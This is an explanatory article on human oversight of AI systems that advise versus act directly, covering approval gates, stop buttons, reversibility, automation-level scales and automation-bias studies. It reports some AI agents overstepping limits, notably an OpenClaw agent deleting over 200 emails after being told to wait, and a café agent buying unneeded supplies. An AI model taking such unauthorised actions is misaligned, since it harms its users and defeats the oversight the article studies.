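# Human oversight of AI systems that act directly and of those whose outputs people interpret

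## What separates advice from action

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what it does and can approve, correct or stop it. How well they can do this depends a great deal on whether the system's output takes effect directly or through a person. The output of an *advisory system* has no effect until someone interprets and acts on it. A standard example is a risk score that a judge reads before deciding on parole. The output of a *direct-acting system* itself changes something, for example by sending an email or completing a payment.

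The same model can advise or act. Suppose a language model produces the line "order 40 boxes". On a manager's screen this is advice, which the manager may follow, change or ignore. If a purchasing program receives the line and treats it as an instruction, the business has bought 40 boxes. If the right number was 4, the model has made the same mistake in both cases, but only in the first can the manager catch it before the order is placed. Whether a system advises or acts therefore depends mostly on how somebody connected it to other things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes this argument more generally, treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable system may have to consult its user before every step, while a program whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without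 supervision.

Anyone deciding how much oversight an AI system needs must ask when a person who decides whether to act on its output prevents errors. They must also ask what has to replace that person when the system acts directly.

### A shop assistant and its tools

The owner of a small shop might set up an AI assistant to deal with suppliers. The assistant reads their emails, drafts and sends replies, and orders stock. Suppose a candle maker writes that prices will go up on Monday. The assistant sees from the stock list that candles are running low, drafts a reply and decides on an order of 40 boxes, although the shop sells about 4 a month.

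People have let AI systems act directly with real money. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a small automated store in its San Francisco office (a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout) where a Claude model maintained the inventory and set the prices. Anthropic later reported that the store lost money over time.

The shop's assistant is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing and using tools by itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes these steps as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. The tools matter most to the difference between advice and action. In Anthropic's example, a model that handles travel expenses can read a receipt without tools but needs them to file it.

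A *tool call* is a single request by an agent to another program, for example to read a file, send a message or make a payment. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software, every tool has a name and a schema that sets out the inputs it accepts. An ordering tool might take a product, a quantity and a supplier. The model writes a request with these inputs, the software around the model sends it to the program behind the tool, and that program places the order and returns a result for the model to read. Because the model only writes text, an *approval request* can be added before the order is placed. This is a pause in which a person must allow or refuse the proposed action.

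Many tool calls, such as looking up the stock list, change nothing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes between agents that can only read from a system and agents that can also write to it. If the owner gave the assistant only reading tools, it could work through a hundred steps and still be an advisory system, because the candles would not arrive until the owner ordered them.

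### Four routes from output to effect

The 40 boxes can reach the candle maker by four routes, which differ in what a person has to do along the way:

1. A person reads the output and decides.
2. A person approves an action that the system has prepared.
3. The system acts, and a person can stop or undo the action.
4. The system acts and nobody looks.

When the owner reads and decides, the assistant only displays a recommendation. The owner opens the supplier's website, picks the candles and types the quantity. The error reaches the order only if the owner doesn't catch it while reading the recommendation, recalling last month's sales or typing 40. The owner can also choose a different product or supplier. The risks here are mainly human errors. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists misinterpretation and over-reliance as typical risks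 of systems that assist a human decision-maker, and incorrect actions as a typical risk once the AI drives the decisions.

Approving an action that an assistant has prepared is less work than working it out oneself. The assistant fills in the order form, and the software pauses until the owner clicks to allow or refuse. Some commercial products already work in roughly this way. GrubMarket, a food supply company, has introduced an agent that prepares distributors' purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026). The person still decides whether the order goes ahead, but now only has to look for faults in it, and may find none in a bad order. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes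 an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent put four cartons of 18 eggs each into an online shopping cart, although his list had no eggs on it. Smith checked out the cart anyway, and 72 eggs came to the house. He had a real chance to stop the order at checkout, though this one anecdote doesn't establish how closely he looked.

A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, the owner can sensibly approve the request "restock candles before the price rise" and still end up with 40 boxes, because the request doesn't give the quantity.

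When the system acts and a person can stop or undo the action, the assistant places the order and notifies the owner, who has perhaps an hour before the candle maker starts packing. Oversight then depends on the owner seeing the notice in time and the stop button working, and either can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main email inbox to an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal assistants. She instructed it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2026).

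Yue had asked for advice, but the agent had a working delete tool, and only a sentence in its instructions kept it from using it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives a likely cause. The large inbox filled the agent's working memory, which the software then compressed to keep going, and this kind of compression can drop earlier instructions. The system was direct-acting all along, and only looked advisory while it followed the instruction. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is to enforce human approval through controls in the surrounding system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. For the shop, this would mean an ordering tool that cannot run until the owner clicks, even if the model has lost the instruction to wait.

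Finally, the system may act without anyone checking its action while it can still be changed. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that had worked with Anthropic on the office store, put an agent running on Google's Gemini model in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu called for. A member of Andon Labs' staff suspected that the agent lost track of what it had already ordered. People were around the whole time, making sandwiches and taking the agent's instructions over Slack, but their presence couldn't prevent a bad order unless someone checked it in time to change it. Someone who reviews the invoices on Friday may well improve next week's orders, but this week's will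 already have arrived.

One assistant can use several of these routes at once. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. The shop owner might approve every order but let the assistant answer routine questions by itself. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular action is under human control than to ask this about a whole product.

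### In the loop and on the loop

A system is commonly said to have a *human in the loop* if a person must act before any effect occurs, either by reading the output and deciding what to do or by approving an action the system has prepared. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. Formal scales of automation make finer distinctions.

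Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in the loop a gate and a person on the loop a switch, which is a better picture than the loop. They distinguish the two by what happens when the person does nothing. Software that is about to order 40 boxes of candles might send the owner the message "Approve this order?" or "This order goes out in ten minutes unless you cancel". An attentive owner could stop the order with either message, but if the owner is asleep, nothing is ordered after the first message and 40 boxes arrive after the second. The distinction has little to do with elapsed time. If the software holds the day's orders until somebody has gone through them in the evening, that person can still correct every one before it takes effect.

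Not everybody uses the words this way, which makes it harder for buyers to compare products. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and calls advisory systems "AI in the loop". The Model Context Protocol recommends that there always be a human in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations". A confirmation prompt, which the protocol also recommends, would provide that ability, but so would a cancel button, even if nobody is watching it. Buyers therefore learn little from a vendor's statement that its product keeps a human in the loop unless the vendor also explains what the product does when the human doesn't respond.

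The same looseness affects the best available figures on actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but that description can cover very different degrees of oversight. The study is more precise about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. New users automatically approved everything in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. As people gain confidence, they seem to move from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it when they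 see a need. The interruptions suggest that at least some of them keep watching, but not that they step in at the right moments.

### What undoing an action takes

A person who can only step in afterwards needs the action to be reversible. *Reversibility* is how fully, quickly and at what cost someone can undo the effect of an action. Exact restoration is a demanding standard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores that state must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

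If the assistant overwrites a figure in the shop's stock list, the owner can probably meet all three conditions by restoring a saved version, but restoring the whole file also wipes out whatever a colleague has entered in the meantime. A sent email fails the last condition as soon as the supplier reads it, even if the shop deletes its own copy. The candle order falls in between. The supplier may agree to take 36 boxes back for a fee, which Waghmare and Sufi would class as compensation instead of restoration because the owner's position is then acceptable but not the same as before.

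This makes reversibility a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if its outcomes can be undone at a cost of at most *k*. An owner willing to pay a return fee of up to £20 can treat the order as reversible if the fee is £15, but should not if it is £200.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, but nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so an assistant that spends its day writing to suppliers and buying things will have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

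### Advice that nobody weighs

A person who passes on a system's output without thinking about it provides little protection against errors. Suppose the owner, who is busy, gets into the habit of copying the assistant's number into the supplier's website every Tuesday without checking it. The system is still nominally advisory, with a human in the loop, but errors get through much as they would if the assistant were connected directly to the purchasing program.

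The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that a reviewer stops. If the assistant gets 5 orders in 100 wrong and the owner's catch rate is 80%, 1 bad order in 100 reaches a supplier. If the catch rate is zero, all 5 do, just as they would with no owner. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against the evidence, can lower the catch rate. So can approval fatigue, the decline in attention that approval requests bring on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make the overseer's job harder than earlier tools did. A search engine's user judges the results it returns, while an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a plan that is already under way.

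Baum and Laux accept that, under their own categories, a person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judgement, is still a gate in the causal sense but provides no meaningful oversight. Courts have also begun to look beyond the human's formal position. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though the score alone does not grant or refuse a loan.

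Still, even an inattentive owner provides some protection. Someone who types in each order by hand can place only so many in a morning, so a fault in the assistant does its damage slowly, and an order for 4,000 boxes might get the attention of a person who would have approved 40 without checking. With a direct connection, the assistant could repeat the mistake with every supplier in the address book before the shop opens.

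## Scales for classifying how much a system does by itself

Sorting systems into "in the loop" and "on the loop" is too coarse for comparing products or writing policy. Researchers and regulators have developed finer scales since the 1970s, but these don't all measure the same thing. Some rank systems by what the computer does and others by what remains for the user, and the scale for medical software also accounts for how much harm a wrong answer could do. Depending on the scale, "Level 4" can mean a system that only makes suggestions or one that does nearly everything by itself.

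### Where suggesting turns into executing

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation for machines that people operate remotely under water. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The levels, in the version that later writers usually quote, look like this when applied to the candle order:

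| Level | What the computer does | The candle order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The owner works out and places the order |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Every supplier and pack size |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Three possible quantities |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Order 40 boxes" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The order waits for a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out in ten minutes unless the owner cancels |
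| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The owner gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The owner has to ask what the assistant bought |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The owner may never hear of the order |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The owner has no say |

Up to level 4 the assistant is an advisory system, and from level 5 it places the order itself. In Baum and Laux's terms, the owner is a gate at level 5 and a switch at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the owner finds out afterwards. That difference matters if the supplier accepts cancellations until noon, because an owner who has to ask what the assistant bought will usually ask too late.

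### Four stages of one decision

A single level for a whole decision doesn't show which parts a computer does and which a person does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be manual, fully automatic or anything in between.

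In the shop, the assistant might collect emails and stock figures by itself and work out when the candles will run out, while the owner picks the quantity and types in the order. Or the owner could decide from memory to buy 4 boxes a month and have software place the orders, so that only the last stage is automatic.

By the time the assistant asks for approval, it has already gathered the facts, interpreted them and picked the number, so the owner controls only the last of the four stages. This is easy to miss on the ten-level scale.

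Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each kind of automation first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This order makes some sense for pilots and plant operators, who must be ready to take over. Putting consequences second seems hard to justify for an agent with a company credit card.

### Levels named for the user's role

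Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what the user does. They take a single request, for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and describe how the same agent would handle it at five levels:

- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The two divide up a shared plan, and the user can take over any of the agent's work.
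- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work but comes to the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment or pause the agent, but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
- Level 5, the user as observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

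The difference between consulting and approving is clearest at the end of the task. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent has already picked a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm that choice.

Approval is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the computer needs approval before it executes its suggestion, whereas Feng and colleagues' approver sees only the actions the agent refers to them. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. They also count other AI systems as possible users, so a buyer told that an agent has an "approver" should check that the approver is a person.

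To verify a developer's claim about an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no user, then gradually adding user involvement until it passes. An agent that passes alone is at level 5. But an agent can fail the first round either because it stopped to wait for a person or because it couldn't do the task. Unless somebody reads the logs closely, the result doesn't show whether the failure came from design or capability, which the essay otherwise carefully separates.

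### How medical regulators bring in the stakes

None of these levels would change if the assistant ordered fireworks instead of candles. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, built the stakes into its scale. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three uses of a program's output. Software *informs* if its output won't trigger any immediate or near-term action. It *drives* clinical management if the output helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or guides the next step. It *treats or diagnoses* if people or connected devices will use the output to take action immediately or soon. The category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), depends on this use and on the patient's situation:

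| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the information the clinician already has, is in category III. Software that stores blood pressure readings for a later appointment is in category I.

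Category IV, the highest, also includes software that only advises. A program that analyses brain scans of stroke patients falls into it even if a physician reads the result and gives the drug. The physician has very little time to question the result. Whether software advises or acts therefore matters less to regulators than how much the next step depends on its output.

IMDRF lists the user's ability to notice a wrong output among the factors that affect patient safety, but this ability affects the category only indirectly, through the definition of a serious situation. That definition assumes that there is normally enough time to spot a bad recommendation. If lay people use the software in such a situation without professional support, the situation counts as critical, and a program that drives treatment moves from category II to category III without any change to its code.

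IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the older scheme. Manufacturers can now describe software as non-autonomous, supervised, conditionally autonomous or autonomous. Conditionally autonomous software might clear normal findings by itself and send only the abnormal ones to a clinician. The document also covers how far the intended users can evaluate the software's reasoning. Users can follow a flow chart of decisions from start to finish, but they can only partly check reasoning shown by highlighting the influential areas of an image, and they can't check a black box at all. Manufacturers use these headings to describe their software, and there is no formula for converting the description into a category.

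### What happens when the automation fails

To use the levels in decisions about oversight, it helps to know how moving up a level affects the people involved. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level or a later stage as more automation. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

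While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). After a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34 across nine experiments). People also tended to be less aware of what was happening when there was more automation (−0.29 across 11). Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls farther. They found no medium degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

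The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments in which automation crossed from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation there was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The suggested explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. If this is right, an important boundary lies within advisory systems. "Candles are low, and the shop sells 4 boxes a month" and "order 40 boxes" are both advice, but in the second the system has chosen the action.

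That −0.90 calls for a good deal of caution, however, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis's own team ran both. In another of the 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people were by contrast more aware of the situation and had less work when the computer selected the option. A breakdown also differs from the shop's main problem, which is an assistant that keeps working smoothly while ordering ten times too much. The awareness measure is closer to this problem because it counted cases in which people followed wrong advice without noticing, but the effect on that measure was weaker.

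### Do the levels help designers?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think designers should consider abandoning the levels. Their main objection to the meta-analysis is that 14 of its 18 experiments used students as participants. Of the other four, one found that more automation improved routine performance, one found that it made routine performance worse, and two found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation had no effect on routine performance or workload, but it improved the operators' awareness of the situation.

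This is a good reason not to make confident predictions about professionals. The levels may still affect them, since only one of these five experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Research on partly automated driving hasn't settled the question either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload and attention as mixed.

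Jamieson and Skraaning's examples from practice are harder to rebut. Several airlines wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies and later removed them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger, an oil services company, asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The same problem arises with AI agents. One shop's assistant may correct the stock list automatically but need approval for payments, while another shop's does the reverse, so neither is at a higher level overall.

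According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who were replying to David Kaber's article on the levels, Kaber concedes that the experiments conflict, the predictions are imprecise, and the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. EE World reports that Kaber's article also notes the criticism that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, which is both a legal and a design question. Kaber argues that the levels are useful and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, so the field should refine them before discarding them. Kaber cites the driving levels of SAE, the automotive engineers' society, as a sign of their usefulness. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that those levels leave out automatic emergency braking, and that more detail won't fix a faulty concept. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, sides more with Kaber,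 arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can each address some of the concerns about its usefulness.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the ladder because it assumes that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. An airbag has high automation and low control, because nobody has time to intervene, and a bicycle has the opposite. A surgical robot is highly automated but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. The shop owner could similarly cap candle orders at 6 boxes and let the assistant order freely within the cap. The assistant would do more by itself than if it asked about every order, and the owner would control the quantity more firmly than by hurriedly approving each one. Shneiderman supports the framework with examples rather than experiments,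 though, and doesn't say how to measure either axis.

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw have also criticised the levels. They start from how people and machines depend on each other. For instance, the assistant needs to know that the owner has already ordered candles by phone, and no level of automation covers that. Johnson and colleagues describe the machine as a partner in the work. Shneiderman rejects this too, arguing that computers are not teammates and should support what people do.

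The critics seem to be right that the levels predict little outside the laboratory. But Sheridan and Verplank never intended them as design guidance, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people took them. The levels work better as vocabulary. If two colleagues both say that orders "need approval" but mean different things, they can quickly clear this up by asking whether they mean level 5 or level 6.

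### The shop assistant on four scales

The table below classifies the assistant's actions one by one. The medical scale applies here only by analogy.

| Action | Ten levels | Last stage automated | User's role | Medical scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that candles are running low | 1 | Analysis | Operator | Informs |
| Recommends 40 boxes | 4 | Choice | Operator | Drives |
| Prepares the order and waits for a click | 5 | Choice, then execution on approval | Approver | Drives |
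| Places the order after ten minutes unless cancelled | 6 | Execution | Between approver and observer | Treats |
| Answers a supplier's email and notifies the owner | 7 | Execution | Observer | Treats |
| Corrects the stock list and notifies the owner | 7 | Execution | Observer | Treats |

Some of the entries fit badly. The report about low stock gets level 1, "no help", because the assistant offers no options, although the owner may find it the most helpful thing the assistant does. The ten-minute window matches none of the user's roles, since the owner can do more than watch but doesn't have to approve anything. If a policy requires a single label for the whole assistant, it would be sensible to follow IMDRF's rule for software with several uses, which gives the software the highest category that any of its uses would get.

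More seriously, the last two rows are identical, although the owner can undo the stock correction much more easily than the email. The medical scale comes closest to including reversibility because it considers whether a patient could suffer irreversible harm, but it has no entry for whether someone can undo what the software did.

The levels also don't account for the number of actions. An assistant that answers one email a day and one that answers 3,000 in a morning are both at level 7. A system whose owner approves five orders a week is at level 5, and so is one whose owner approves 500 a day, though approval fatigue is a much greater danger for the second owner. IMDRF says that the speed at which software can spread contributes to its risk, but its 2014 category table doesn't include the number of users. A table like this for a real system should therefore also list how often each action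 happens and how hard it would be to undo.

Finally, a click counts as approval no matter who clicks. The owner can compare an order for 40 boxes with last month's sales. But if the assistant prepares a product safety declaration for imported candles, an owner who doesn't know the rules can only accept or refuse it blindly. Both requests are still at level 5 with the user as approver. Of the four scales, only the medical one changes a rating because of who the user is, through its rule on lay users. Knowing the candle trade well isn't enough either, because the owner can't judge the order from a message that leaves out how many boxes the shop sells.

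## Making a person's interpretation a real check

Having a person read an AI system's advice prevents errors only if that person can tell a bad output from a good one and is willing to reject it. A reader needs five things for this, and each can easily go missing:

- Knowledge of the subject. A new employee may not know that 40 boxes of candles is a lot. Experts can lose their knowledge too. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues now apply to AI agents: the more the system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in.
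- Evidence that doesn't come from the system. The owner can check the number against the till records, but not against the assistant's own summary of them. If only the assistant still reads the suppliers' emails, nobody else knows what the suppliers wrote.
- Time. Someone who gets 60 recommendations an hour has a minute for each, including those that need a phone call.
- Authority to disagree. Staff who must write a justification whenever they reject a recommendation, and never when they accept one, will tend to accept.
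- A reason to look. After 200 sensible orders in a row, checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and usually it is. This gets worse as the system improves.

### How a suggestion changes the reader's judgement

Even a reader who has all five can be swayed by the suggestion itself. Besides automation bias, the reader may be subject to anchoring bias, which pulls people towards an answer they see before forming their own. Suppose the owner reads "order 40 boxes", thinks this is far too many, and overrules the assistant by ordering 20, which is still five months' supply.

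The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how strong the effect can be among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. Real products might have a weaker effect, since few would be wrong in 30% of cases without users noticing.

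Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

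The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much wrong advice hurt the physicians' performance compared with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals suggests they would have. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations pushed the professionals' accuracy well below its baseline.

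Other studies report much smaller effects, partly because they use a different denominator. In a pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful error from the AI in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted about a tenth of its errors. That's still far better than the radiologists did. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether a tissue sample was above or below a threshold of 25% tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of these switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

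*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with patients in real clinics, also provides some reassuring evidence. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had used a chatbot's assessments from the notes of those who had not, so the physicians probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the trial can't show whether they would have caught a bad assessment, because nobody deliberately included any.

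### When people improve on the system

A reader can also turn good advice into a bad decision, and the catch rate doesn't measure this. Suppose that in every 100 orders, the owner stops 4 of the assistant's 5 bad ones but also turns 10 of the 95 good ones into bad ones. Then 11 bad orders go out, compared with 5 if the owner had accepted them all unchanged.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed them. A plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. The combination also did better at creating content, according to MIT Sloan's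 summary. However, a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than the person alone.

The physician trials fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Researchers then built a version of GPT for working with clinicians, which showed where its view and the clinician's agreed and differed. In their trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, it raised diagnostic scores by 7 to 10 points. But the clinicians with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone, according to the review in *AI Consilium* (2026). Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal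 JAMA, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

This suggests that accurate systems can still need readers, but that readers should be asked for information the system lacks rather than for a second guess at what it does well. The owner may know that a customer has booked the shop's candles for a wedding, or that the supplier is about to close. The severity of errors also matters. An owner who often changes a correct order of 4 boxes to 5, but always stops a mistaken order for 40, makes the assistant less accurate but still makes the shop safer by preventing the larger error.

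Later work also questions whether the older experiments gave people a fair chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice, made about 30 decisions and never found out which were right. Only 10 of the studies included conditions where participants learned the correct answers.

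Berger and colleagues compared a person and an AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. The pair scored 0.17 standard deviations lower when people got no feedback on how the AI's advice turned out and 0.12 higher when they did, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers, with the pair scoring 0.31 lower without feedback and 0.30 higher with it. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn when to distrust an assistant if they never get that feedback.

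### Invented citations in court

Many lawyers have filed citations to cases that a language model made up, even though lawyers should be well placed to check AI-written text. They know the subject, they can find out in minutes whether each cited case exists, and they sign the result.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the count at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he's right, we can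 infer little from it about whether lawyers check more carefully.

Some of these failures were by people representing themselves. In October 2026 Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 18 of 100 confirmed or suspected cases to lawyers or their teams and 64 to people without a lawyer. These counts are not error rates, since nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Charlotin doesn't consider the problem major, while Lee, who had expected better technology to solve it by now, still finds it significant.

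*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes how a check failed at a well-prepared firm in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. The cases were real, but some of the quotations and legal propositions were not. After the other side pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500.

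He had the knowledge, evidence and authority to catch the errors, but he seems to have lacked a reason to look, because two other people had supposedly looked already. In another Delaware case, time was the problem. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules of professional conduct, but fined only the colleagues.

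Better tools don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research products that retrieve real documents still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Remedies and what they cost

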